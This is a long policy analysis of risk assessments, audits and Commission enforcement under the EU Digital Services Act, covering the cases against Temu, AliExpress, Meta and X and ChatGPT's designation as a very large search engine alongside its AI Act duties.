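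Many of the numbers in the reports do not support the claims companies base on them. X reported that users appealed about 2% of the posts whose reach it had restricted with a label, and that 1% of those appeals succeeded. X concluded that the labels were about 99% accurate. But the figure covers only posts whose authors appealed, and it does not account for harmful posts that X never labelled. ECNL also points out that the figure concerns a single label, but X used it to support a much broader claim about illegal content.

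In the first half of 2025, TikTok received over 3 million complaints about its moderation and reinstated around 1.3 million items, or 43%, while reporting that its automated moderation was more than 98% accurate. The 43% and 98% figures could both be right, because people are more likely to appeal against wrong decisions. If all 1.3 million reversals corrected automated errors, they would amount to 2% of 65 million decisions. ECNL nevertheless treats the figures as a sign of a high error rate that TikTok should have explained. It is right that TikTok should have reconciled them in its risk assessment, since readers cannot do so from what TikTok published.

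Companies have also written more about what users post than about how their own products work. Snap's first assessment included seven pages on wellbeing but dealt mostly with harmful content, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025). It did not address whether disappearing messages, or a feature that suggested adults' accounts to minors, might add to the risk.

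Parts of the reports published in late 2026 are more specific. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with the Commission's guidelines. Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks, and Google added the use of AI by people thinking about suicide. Other gaps remain. TikTok said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear whether that was all the synthetic video on the platform. X, which is under investigation over sexual images made with its own Grok chatbot, discussed such images mainly as something people make elsewhere.

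The Commission is partly responsible for the lack of common measures. In Jahangir's *Evaluating the First Systemic Risk and Audit Reports* (2025), Hilary Ross of the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, investors, academics and civil society groups, noted that industries with compulsory risk assessments normally have agreed methods and benchmarks. The first assessors under the DSA had no such methods or benchmarks. In March 2026 ECNL was still asking the Commission to tell platforms which data they must disclose.

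### Evidence the companies already had

American lawsuits have made it harder for a company to claim that nobody knows how to measure something as vague as a risk to children's wellbeing. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares the European risk assessments of Meta and TikTok with internal documents that became public when families, school districts and states sued the companies.

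TikTok's 2025 assessment lists tools for managing screen time among its protections against excessive use, but gives little information about whether they work. TikTok had measured this internally. Between January 2024 and January 2025, daily time-limit reminders were active for 77% to 91% of users, because TikTok had switched them on by default. Only about 1.5% of users had turned on screen-time breaks, and at most 1.8% had turned on sleep reminders. TikTok also found that 91% of users watched less than five seconds of videos suggesting a break.

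TikTok had set a limit on how well the tools could work. According to the documents, a senior executive would accept a fall of up to 5% in the time that minors and excessive users spent on the app. The heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent at least 242 minutes a day on it, and a 5% cut from 242 minutes would leave about 230. An employee warned that the tools could also reduce revenue. The risk assessment did not mention the 5% limit, which a regulator would want to know about when judging whether the measures were "effective".

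Meta's assessments similarly described parental supervision tools without saying how many families used them. As of March 2025, 0.38% of young Instagram users in the United States were enrolled. Before launching an optional reminder to take a break, Meta predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use it, and only 0.4% did.

These documents mostly concern American users, and some are undated or older than the latest safety features. Lawyers suing the companies selected many of them, and the companies say they have not yet had a full chance to respond. The figures therefore do not prove that the same tools failed in Europe, but they show that the companies could measure adoption and effects and had done so for their own purposes. The Commission may know more than the public, because companies must keep the documents behind their assessments for at least three years and hand them over on request,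 though officials have to know what to ask for.

### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

The company chooses and pays the auditor who might be expected to find such data and insist on its inclusion. While the DSA was still a proposal, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned that auditors could become dependent on the very large companies they were supposed to check. Only a couple of dozen services need these audits, and some have the same owner, so an auditor that loses one client may struggle to replace the work.

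By law, an auditor cannot have sold the company related consulting services in the previous 12 months and must promise not to sell any in the following 12. Its fee cannot depend on the result, and it cannot audit the same company under the DSA for more than ten years in a row. The company must give the auditor access to its data, staff and premises, and cannot interfere with the report or the choice of samples. It must also attach its contract with the auditor to the report.

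Under all of these rules, the company can still hire a different auditor the next year. The company also influences the test itself, because the auditor must base its compliance criteria on the company's own controls and benchmarks. If the auditor thinks a benchmark is weak, it can say so and still give a positive conclusion with comments. Broughton Micova found that EY's audits of Google and Meta described the companies' benchmarks for enforcing their terms fairly, but that these were statements of intent and definitions rather than targets, which leaves an auditor little basis for failing a company.

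The results so far suggest that auditors are not fully captured by their clients. FTI Consulting publicly rejected its client's main argument, and most services received a negative overall opinion. But auditors have been toughest on concrete duties that are easy to check. In 2025, 43% of services failed the duty to tell people who report illegal content what the platform has decided and how they can challenge the decision. The failure rate was under 10% on whether a company has done enough about addiction or election interference, which is a matter of judgement. Auditors' dependence on their clients could explain the difference, but so could the vagueness of the law, and the published audits don't provide enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

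The Commission could appoint the auditors and charge the companies for the cost, as it already charges them a yearly fee for its own supervision. This would address the auditors' dependence on the companies they audit, but they would still need a clear standard to apply.

### Griffin's critique

Griffin, a legal scholar, doubts that better metrics and more independent auditors would be enough. In Griffin's view, the language of risk management makes political choices look like technical ones. Suppose a platform changes its algorithm so that fewer people see political disinformation, and the change also hides some independent news and commentary. Some people gain and others lose. The DSA requires the company to act proportionately, but whether a measure is proportionate depends on its purpose, which people disagree about. If compliance staff decide this internally, the people who lose may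 never learn that anyone made a choice.

The DSA also requires each company to assess its own service, which can hide problems that the companies create together. Most large platforms ban sexually explicit content, and each can defend the ban as a way to protect children. When they all ban it, sex workers and some LGBT people may have no large platform on which to speak freely. No company has to address that result in its own assessment. A company is also unlikely to conclude that it should give up its business model, even if critics think that tracking users to sell advertising causes the harm. Griffin compares this to oil companies that report falling emissions from their drilling and leave out the emissions from burning the oil.

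The Digital Services Act lets companies decide first what the risks are and how to reduce them. Because Article 34 is so broad, a company can often choose the risks and remedies that suit it, and it can even relabel old practices. Griffin gives the example of a filter that keeps advertisements away from unsuitable content, which a company could present as a child safety measure. TikTok's 5% limit closely fits this part of the argument, because the company offered a safety tool on condition that it did not disrupt the business much.

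Griffin recognises that giving the state more control would not solve the problem either. Officials and police could press platforms to remove lawful speech by citing a vague duty to reduce risk, without a law or court order that anyone could challenge. Companies might comply because removing more posts usually costs them less than redesigning a product.

The critique is convincing about how the law divides up the problem, but parts of it would apply to almost any regulation. Someone has to decide how much lawful commentary to lose to reduce disinformation, and a detailed statute could be worse for free speech than a flexible duty. Griffin also accepts that a law can limit corporate power in useful ways without dismantling the companies. Regulators can also look beyond content. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, and the way the company had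 assessed and reduced its risks, breached the DSA.

### What disclosure has exposed

Defenders of the system can point to information that the public did not have before. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that by February 2026 users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and that the platforms had reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30%. These figures come from the DSA's rules on complaints and transparency rather than from the risk assessments, but outsiders can test the assessments against them, as ECNL did with TikTok and YouTube.

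Audits have also led to changes. After its first audit, LinkedIn promised to give people more information when they reported content and to make it easier to complain. Meta's auditor objected that Meta's transparency reports lacked measures of accuracy, and Meta had added them by the time the audit came out. Both changes are modest and concern duties that are easy to check. Broughton Micova argues that audits could have a similar effect on systemic risks if regulators and others made their expectations clearer.

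Even risk assessments that reveal little can help researchers work out which tests and documents probably exist, and so what to request under Article 40. A researcher who reads that TikTok relies on screen-time tools could, for example, ask how many European teenagers use them and whether those teenagers spend less time on the app. Svea Windwehr of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Jahangir that the assessments were mainly a compliance exercise and that she had not expected them to contain a "smoking gun".

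Such requests could give Europeans the kind of evidence that Americans have obtained only by suing. It is too early to say how often they will succeed. According to EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), some platforms may restrict access, as X has done, and many organisations lack the technical skills to analyse the data.

Regulators need this outside evidence too. The Commission and national regulators based their first joint overview of systemic risks, published in 2025, mainly on what companies and outside groups had said publicly. Scott (2025) observed in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* that regulators still depended on the companies to flag potential problems more than two years after the law came into force. The regulators expected data access for researchers to give them a fuller picture in later reports.

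## Enforcement against Temu, AliExpress and Meta

An auditor can criticise a very large platform's risk assessment, but only the Commission can fine the company for a bad one. It first did so on 28 May 2026, when it fined the Chinese marketplace Temu €200 million. On 20 July it fined AliExpress, a marketplace owned by China's Alibaba, €550 million, the largest DSA fine so far. On 3 December it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The DSA lets companies choose how to assess their risks, so in each case the Commission had to explain why the company's method was not good enough.

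### The steps of a case

The DSA lets the European Commission investigate a company before opening formal proceedings, either on its own initiative or at a national regulator's request. It usually starts with a request for information. A company can ignore a "simple" request without risking a fine, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. If the Commission issues the request as a formal decision, the company must also answer on time. The Commission can also put questions to other businesses, including the auditors who checked the company.

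Officials can also enter a company's offices, copy its records, seal rooms and require staff to explain how its algorithms work. The police can help if the company resists. The Commission can separately order access to databases and algorithms, and appoint outside experts to examine them.

Once the Commission opens formal proceedings, national regulators can no longer pursue the same matter. The Commission can then order interim measures, on much the same conditions as under the AI Act. The company can offer binding commitments to settle all or part of the case.

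Unless the company's commitments resolve all of the Commission's concerns, the Commission sends it preliminary findings, which set out the suspected breach and the changes the Commission wants. The company has at least 14 days to reply and can see most of the evidence. The European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, gives its view. If the Commission decides that the company broke the law, it must publish the main content of its decision.

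The maximum fine is 6% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, twice the percentage that the AI Act sets for developers of general-purpose models. For misleading answers or refusing an inspection, the maximum is 1%. The Commission can also impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company fails to obey. Eunews (2026) puts Alibaba's turnover at €120 billion. On that figure, the limits would be:

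6% × €120 billion = €7.2 billion

5% × (€120 billion ÷ 365) ≈ €16 million a day

In *Digital Services Act*, Peers (2026) gives the second limit as 5% of annual turnover per day. Article 76 is awkwardly worded, but on that reading a company could owe a full year's turnover after 20 days, which legislators probably did not intend.

A company that breaks one of the special duties for very large services must also write an action plan that includes an independent audit of whether the company carries it out. The Board has a month to comment, and the Commission then has another month to accept or reject the plan and set a deadline. If serious harm continues after every other power has failed, the Commission can ask a national regulator to seek a court order restricting access to the service.

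### The fine on X

The Commission issued its first DSA fine, €120 million, against X in December 2025. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, describes it as a case about transparency duties. The fine did not depend on the quality of a risk assessment. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users, that its public archive of advertisements was hard to search and unreliable, and that X restricted researchers' access to public data. Brussels Signal's *Musk's X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court* (2026) divides the fine into about €45 million for the checkmarks, €35 million for the archive and €40 million for data access.

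Duties like these are specific enough for an official to check directly. Article 39, for example, lists what an advertising archive must contain, so an official can open the archive and see what is missing. Article 34, however, requires a company to assess its risks "diligently", so an official who thinks an assessment fell short has to show what a diligent company would have done differently.

### Testing what Temu sold

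Temu became subject to the stricter duties after the Commission designated it in May 2024, when it had tens of millions of EU users, according to PPC Land's *EU hits Temu with €200m DSA fine over illegal product risk failures* (2026). The Commission sent its first request for information the following month and opened proceedings on 31 October.

To check Temu's account of the risk, the Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products from the site as an ordinary customer would. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to severe risks, because they contained too much of a harmful chemical or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. Data from customs and product safety authorities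 also showed high rates of illegal goods in the categories tested.

The Commission also used information from third parties. Consumer groups had been complaining about Temu since 2024, when the European organisation BEUC took its complaint to the Commission. BEUC's *Commission's findings on Temu is a first step* recounts that 17 of its members and other groups filed the same complaint with national authorities that year.

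The announcement gives no exact percentages, and the testers sampled only some of what Temu sells, so the results do not show what share of all its products is illegal. The Commission only had to show that Temu had seriously underestimated the risk, and a test that Temu could easily have run itself was good evidence of this.

In its 2024 risk assessment, Temu relied on general information about online shopping and made too little use of evidence about its own site, such as public reports and product tests. It also failed to examine properly whether its recommendation algorithms and its programme for influencers who promote products could spread illegal goods further.

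The Commission fined Temu for its risk assessment alone, before deciding whether its safeguards were adequate. This makes sense as a deterrent. If the Commission could punish only weak safeguards, a company might avoid finding out how dangerous its products were, because its own research could later become evidence against it. A large fine for a poor assessment gives the company a financial reason to investigate.

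The first decision required Temu to improve its assessment but did not directly require it to sell fewer dangerous chargers. The Commission did not reach preliminary findings on Temu's safeguards until 17 November 2026. Temu had identified toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk categories but did not prioritise them for physical checks, according to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026). It asked sellers for test reports on only a very small share of products and often did not check the reports it received. Its moderators looked mainly at listing information and Temu's own terms, which may reveal little about whether a product is safe.

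The Commission also thinks that Temu failed to increase its inspections and its number of human moderators as fast as its listings grew. Sellers could commit many serious violations before Temu suspended any of their stores, and a seller who lost one store could carry on with another. Temu can still contest all of these findings.

### AliExpress and the single metric

The Commission opened its case against AliExpress on 14 March 2024. Besides illegal products, the case covered matters such as how the site handled complaints, identified its sellers and gave researchers access to data. On 18 June 2025 the Commission settled most of the case by accepting binding commitments on matters such as the system for reporting illegal content and the transparency of advertising and recommendations (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*).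 The same day, it issued preliminary findings on the two duties the commitments did not cover, which were to assess and to reduce the risk of illegal products.

Those findings led to the €550 million fine in July 2026. According to Ernicke's *Digital Services Act*, €110 million was for the poor assessment and €440 million for inadequate safeguards.

AliExpress had relied on a single quantitative metric, which covered only part of its moderation. The metric did not properly measure whether the company kept illegal products from appearing, or from reappearing in a similar form, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, which carries the Commission's announcement. An invented example shows how such a number can mislead. Suppose a site has 1,000 illegal listings, and its moderators find 100 and remove 95:

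95 ÷ 100 = 95% of the listings they found

95 ÷ 1,000 = 9.5% of all the illegal listings

A company that reported only the first figure would seem to have the problem under control. That figure would stay at 95% even if sellers relisted half of the removed products under new names. X made a similar mistake when it used the results of users' appeals to claim that its labels were about 99% accurate.

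The Commission ran its own tests and found that a large volume of illegal products still circulated on AliExpress. The site had recommended or advertised many of them before removing them. The company had also overestimated how well its detection system worked, and so failed to recognise that it had too few human moderators. Henna Virkkunen said of this kind of problem that "scale is not an excuse", in the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026).

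AliExpress had most of the safeguards one would expect, but they worked poorly. Some illegal products stayed online for weeks after its system had detected them, and shops stayed open after receiving penalties. Sellers could avoid strict product checks by listing goods in the wrong category, and they got around an understaffed system meant to stop counterfeits. The Commission judged the safeguards by how well they worked, which a reader of a risk assessment usually cannot see.

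AliExpress told the Associated Press that the fine was "disproportionate" and did not adequately reflect its existing controls or the improvements it had made (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). The company also complained that the Commission had given too little weight to its voluntary commitments (Lewis Silkin, 2026, *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million*).

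The fine is about 0.46% of Alibaba's turnover, or roughly a thirteenth of the maximum if the parent company's turnover is the right basis. The Commission had reduced it because the DSA was new. The commitments are a weak defence because they settled other parts of the case. The improvements could matter more, but only if AliExpress can show that they were working before June 2025, since the Commission found that the breach lasted at least until then. Later improvements would only help the company comply in future.

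AliExpress had until 20 October 2026 to submit its action plan, so the Commission's decision should come around 20 December. Ernicke reports that the company then has twelve months to make the changes. AliExpress might therefore not finish until the end of 2027, about four years after the Commission first asked it for information.

### Meta's four annual reports

The case against Meta rests partly on comparing the company's own risk assessments. Meta had identified scam advertisements as a risk, and the risk remained largely unchanged over its first four assessments of Facebook and Instagram, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meanwhile, users in the EU saw millions of these advertisements billions of times. The comparison was possible only because the DSA requires an assessment every year.

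An unchanged risk does not by itself prove that Meta did too little, because fraudsters adapt and a company may have to work harder each year just to keep losses from rising. If the Commission treated every persistent risk as a breach, companies would also have a reason to report progress they had not made.

More specifically, the Commission says that Meta did not properly assess how severe or likely the risk was, or study tactics that scammers used repeatedly. In one of these, an advertisement uses an AI-generated or altered image of a public figure who seems to have made money from an investment, and links to a fraudulent page that may ask for payment details. The Commission also says that Meta lacked effective measures against fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk, and that its tools for users to report them were inadequate.

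These omissions are more convincing than the unchanged risk, because they show what Meta could have done. The Commission suggests verifying advertisers' identities, training reviewers to recognise scams and sharing warning signs with banks. It relied on public evidence, complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators, and Meta's answers to its questions. Meta can now examine the evidence and reply, so the findings are not final.

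Scam advertisements are one of several problems in the Commission's cases against Meta. In earlier preliminary findings, the Commission called Meta's assessment of the risk to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary". In a post for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, Sarah K (2026) says that Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence on how many young children used its services.

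### What an adequate assessment requires

The Commission mostly judges how a company investigated a risk. The company has to look for evidence about its own service and compare its conclusions with what outsiders have found. Any number it uses has to measure what it is claiming. It also has to examine whether its algorithms and advertising make the problem worse, and whether it has enough staff to carry out its safeguards. If a safeguard fails, the next year's assessment should explain why and what the company will change. Lewis Silkin advises platforms to have "robust evidence and meaningful metrics", which is a reasonable summary but doesn't specify which metrics are meaningful.

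The decisions set no limit on how many illegal products a marketplace may have before its safeguards count as inadequate. A company could meet the standard for assessments by measuring a serious problem honestly, without reducing it. It could still be fined under the separate duty to reduce the risk, as AliExpress was.

Dangerous products are also among the easier risks to prove. The law limits the chemicals in a toy, and a laboratory can measure them. No comparable test exists for risks such as damage to civic discourse, so the Commission will have to rely more on research, internal documents and the company's reasoning, all of which leave more room for dispute. Its pending cases on addictive design will show whether it can apply the same standard to a harm that is harder to measure.

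Age checks fall between the two. Officials can easily see that a pornography site only asks visitors to declare that they are adults, but they have to estimate how many children get past the question. The Commission has criticised Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos for their risk assessments and their reliance on such declarations. Pornhub's auditor could only recommend that the company act on a conclusion that now has a regulator's authority behind it.

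### How long the cases took

| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Final decision | Time since opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temu, assessment | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 19 months |
| Temu, safeguards | 31 October 2024 | 17 November 2026 | None yet | 25 months so far |
| AliExpress, both duties | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | 20 July 2026 | 28 months |
| Meta, scam advertisements | April 2024 | 3 December 2026 | None yet | 31 months so far |

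The Commission took 10 months to go from preliminary findings to a decision on Temu's assessment, and 13 months for AliExpress. If it takes as long with Meta, a decision would come between October 2027 and January 2028, more than three years after the case began.

The company needs some of that time to see the evidence and answer it. The early cases may also have been slow because officials had to work out what an adequate assessment was. But the delay means the Commission judges old documents. Its AliExpress decision relied on the company's assessments from 2023 and 2024, and a marketplace can change a great deal in two years. The action plan therefore has to deal with the service as it is now, which may have different problems from the ones in the decision.

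### Challenges in court

A company can challenge a DSA decision at the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice. X, Elon Musk and xAI Holdings challenged the €120 million fine on 16 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. X called the investigation "incomplete and superficial". ADF International, a legal advocacy group that supports X, argues that the Commission can define the rules, investigate companies and fine them with "no meaningful checks and balances". The concern about giving one body all these roles is fair, but the courts can cancel a fine, which is a meaningful check even if it comes late.

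Tar and Crofts (2026) reported on 17 August, in *Temu companies appealing €200m EU fine*, that Temu's parent company, PDD Holdings, and its affiliate Whaleco Technology had also challenged their fine. AliExpress told the Associated Press that it was considering its options, but DW (2026) reported that it planned to appeal.

The courts have so far decided disputes about which services the stricter rules cover. Peers reports that by mid-October 2026, the General Court had rejected challenges by Zalando, Amazon and Stripchat to their designations. Zalando and Amazon had appealed, and challenges by Pornhub, XNXX and XVideos were still pending. Amazon had briefly won permission to delay publishing information about its advertisers during its case, but the Court of Justice overturned that order. Companies therefore cannot count on a court challenge to suspend their duties.

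No court has yet ruled on how good a risk assessment must be. X's case concerns its transparency duties, so Temu's is likely to be the first to raise the question directly. Article 34 does not expressly require a marketplace to buy and test the products it sells, and the judges may have to decide whether a company can assess its risks "diligently" without doing so.

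## ChatGPT under two EU laws

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot subject to the DSA's stricter duties. OpenAI already had duties under the AI Act for the models behind ChatGPT. The company must now manage ChatGPT's risks under both laws, and the same Commission department enforces them.

### Why a chatbot counts as a search engine

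Article 3 of the DSA defines an online search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and returns results "in any format", so the results don't have to be a list of links. When ChatGPT searches the web, it reads pages and writes an answer from them, which fits the definition well. The European Commission's *Recital 119*, one of the AI Act's explanatory notes, gives almost exactly this example. According to a Commission source in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is.

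OpenAI reported an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to March 2026, about three and a half times the threshold. Euronews (2025) reported 120.4 million for the previous six months. ChatGPT has more declared users than Microsoft's Bing (119 million) but fewer than Google Search (364 million), according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). OpenAI's count excludes people who used ChatGPT only for ordinary chat, and the Commission has not endorsed the method.

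The counting method made no difference for ChatGPT, but it could determine whether the rules cover a smaller chatbot. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that all of ChatGPT's users should count, because the software automatically determines when to search and does so for at least 46% of prompts. For example, a rival with 60 million EU users, of whom 40 million see search results in a typical month, would be over the threshold if all its users counted, but under it if only those who see search results counted, as in OpenAI's method.

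Lorente and Gardhouse also consider ChatGPT partly a platform, since paying users can build custom versions and offer them to everyone else. The Commission designated it only as a search engine. The DSA requires platforms, but not search engines, to run a complaints system through which users can contest moderation decisions.

### Whether the designation covers ordinary chat

ChatGPT often answers from what its model learned in training, without searching. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service", but *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the designation does not appear to separate the service's functions. It is therefore unclear how much of ChatGPT the stricter duties cover.

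Earlier designations suggest that a designation of ChatGPT would cover only part of the service. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages, and it based WhatsApp's designation on the users of its Channels feature. In *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act*, Calvet-Bademunt and Barata (2024) thought that a standalone text generator would not fit any of the DSA's categories.

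The argument for a broader answer is based on Article 34, which requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think ordinary chat could be a related system. The Commission says it can now also investigate "any related system", but has not specified which systems it means.

The comparison with private messages is weak. People write the messages on Snapchat, while the same model writes ChatGPT's answers with and without web search, often in a single conversation. Suppose a voter asks when polling day is, and ChatGPT searches the web. The voter then asks which documents to bring, and ChatGPT answers from its training. On the narrow reading, OpenAI would have to assess the risk of the first answer but not the second, although the voter may not notice any difference between them.

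Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT is a search engine even when it doesn't search, because the model has stored information from much of the web and retrieves it on request. This stretches the definition too far, since by the same reasoning an encyclopedia compiled from websites would be a search engine. The "related system" argument is safer. Even if ordinary chat is not a related system, the model itself probably is, because it writes the search answers, so the Commission could ask how OpenAI trained and tested it for that purpose.

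### When the duties begin

News reports disagree about the deadline. Stanciuc (2026) gives the end of November in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, but also writes that OpenAI has four months. PPC Land gives the end of December. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives "by January 2027".

Under the DSA, the four months run from the formal notification. Four months from 31 August is 31 December, so the November date is a month too early. The duties begin around the turn of the year, or slightly later if OpenAI received the formal notification after the announcement.

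OpenAI must finish its first risk assessment by the day the duties begin, but the public will probably wait much longer to read it. For the first group of platforms, about 15 months passed between the assessment and its publication. With the same interval, ChatGPT's first public report would appear in spring 2028, after all the elections of 2027.

### Answers that mislead voters

Suppose ChatGPT gives voters the wrong registration deadline, or describes a party's programme using a page that propagandists wrote for chatbots to find.

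Under the DSA, OpenAI must assess this risk as the company that runs ChatGPT. Article 34 covers negative effects on elections and requires the company to consider deliberate manipulation of its service and differences between countries and languages. Those differences matter because a chatbot may answer questions about German elections reliably but questions about Slovenian ones poorly. ChatGPT began showing advertisements in Europe in August 2026, so OpenAI must consider those too. Lorente and Gardhouse add that a search engine prompts people to look at several sources, while ChatGPT gives them one coherent answer and so less reason to compare sources.

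OpenAI must then reduce the risk, for example by sending people with questions about voting to official websites. It must also pay for a yearly audit and publish the results. Vetted researchers can ask for internal data. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Researchers also have a separate right to publicly accessible data, but it will be less useful for a chatbot because normally only the user sees ChatGPT's answers.

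The Commission's DSA staff check all this together with Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, because OpenAI's EU establishment is in Ireland.

Under the AI Act, OpenAI has duties as the developer of the model. It has signed the code of practice, which requires it to assess the risk of harmful manipulation of large populations, so it should test whether the model could help someone run a persuasion campaign. Giving a user the wrong registration deadline is a mistake rather than manipulation. The Act also limits systemic risk to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and weaker models probably make more mistakes of this kind. OpenAI could therefore reasonably leave such errors out of its work under the Act. It sends its assessments to the AI Office in a confidential report, and the public gets a summary at most.

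The AI Office and the DSA staff both belong to DG Connect, the Commission's department for digital policy. In ChatGPT's case, both laws also apply to the same company. If a search engine provider licensed its model from another company, the provider would have to assess the effect on voters and the developer would have to assess the model, and each might lack evidence that the other held.

### Help with biological weapons

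The DSA covers a small part of this risk. Lorente and Gardhouse list instructions for building weapons among the illegal content that ChatGPT might produce, and Article 34 also mentions public security and public health. OpenAI should therefore consider whether ChatGPT could give users dangerous instructions.

The DSA does not require OpenAI to find out what the model could do without its safeguards, or to protect the model from theft. It also does not cover other companies' products that use the same model. Its stricter duties depend on the number of users, which is a poor guide to the model's danger because a single capable user could be enough to cause serious harm.

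The AI Act deals with the risk much more directly than the Digital Services Act, because its duties depend on what the model can do. The code of practice requires OpenAI to assess this risk before release, normally with outside evaluators, and the AI Office checks the result.

The public sees little of this work. Secrecy is easier to justify here than for elections, since a detailed account of what a model can do with pathogens could help an attacker. But it also makes a poor assessment hard for outsiders to spot, so oversight depends heavily on the AI Office's small technical staff and the evaluators OpenAI has chosen.

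### The presumption in Recital 118

Recital 118 of the AI Act addresses the overlap between the two laws. When a company embeds a model in a very large platform or search engine, the DSA's risk-management rules apply to the model, and the "corresponding obligations" of the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 118*). The presumption does not hold if significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover "emerge and are identified" in the model.

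OpenAI could use this presumption for election risks. If its DSA assessment properly examined how ChatGPT affects voters, the AI Office could accept it instead of asking for a second one. The presumption would help OpenAI very little with biological weapons, because the DSA doesn't cover most of that risk.

The presumption is limited in other ways too:

- It covers only "corresponding" duties. The DSA has no equivalent of the duty to protect a model's weights from theft, for example.
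- It applies only as far as the model is part of the designated service. OpenAI also sells access to its models to other businesses, and a model still in training is not yet part of ChatGPT at all.
- A developer has to examine its model to discover whether it has risks outside the DSA, so it cannot use the presumption as a reason not to look.
- As a recital, it cannot remove the duties in Article 55.

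The recital also leaves unclear whether the company has to comply with the DSA to benefit. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata assume that it does, although the recital, taken literally, requires only that the DSA's rules apply to the model. Their reading is more sensible, because otherwise a company could neglect its DSA assessment and still get credit for it under the AI Act.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

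Under the AI Act, ChatGPT is an AI system, a product built on a model. The original Act left supervision of most AI systems to national authorities but made an exception when one company provided both the model and the system (Recital 161, 2024 text on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 widened this exception. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for a system if its provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. It is also responsible for AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large platform or search engine, even if the model came from an unrelated company. The change took effect on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. ChatGPT met the first condition on that day and the second four weeks later, when the Commission designated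 it.

National authorities still supervise some systems that would otherwise meet the first condition, such as AI in medical devices and systems that courts use to administer justice. They also supervise most of OpenAI's customers. If an employer uses ChatGPT to rank job applicants, for example, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and a national authority supervises the employer. A national authority that suspects OpenAI of a breach can ask the AI Office to look into it.

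The AI Office can inspect the premises of companies whose systems it supervises, accept binding commitments from them, and impose fines and periodic penalty payments, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The office also gained power over certain high-risk systems before they go on sale, because it is responsible for the outside assessment they need. An approved testing body carries out that assessment. An ordinary chatbot would not normally need one.

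For now, the transfer changes little for ChatGPT. The Act's heaviest duties for systems concern high-risk uses, and the Omnibus postponed those duties until at least December 2027 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The more immediate benefit is that one office can examine a model and the product built on it together.

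### Whether the laws complement or duplicate each other

The two laws make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The AI Act requires tests before release but gives the public little information, while the DSA requires published assessments and audits of a service that people already use. Evidence gathered under one law could also be useful under the other. For example, if researchers used the DSA to show that ChatGPT misinformed voters in one language, the cause might be a flaw in the model that affected many other products.

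Sharing that evidence within the Commission may be difficult, even though both teams work in the same department. Under Article 40 of the DSA, officials who obtain a company's data to monitor its compliance may use the data only for that purpose. The AI Office might therefore have to ask OpenAI for the same data again under the AI Act.

Companies can fairly complain about this kind of duplication. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites estimates of a single large platform's annual compliance costs that range from $150 million to €260 million. The lower figure comes from the research arm of CCIA, the trade association that also opposed the AI Office's powers. Neither figure measures the cost of the overlap, which is probably much smaller because OpenAI can use many of the same tests and staff for both laws.

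Calvet-Bademunt and Barata are more worried about free speech. Like Griffin, they think officials could use vague duties to suppress lawful speech, and they stress that the Commission is a political body. Pressure to change what a chatbot says about a war or an election would affect millions of people at once. Their objection is stronger against the rules on misleading answers than against those on biological weapons, where legitimate speech is much less at stake. Publishing the assessments and any changes the Commission demands would make such pressure easier to detect.

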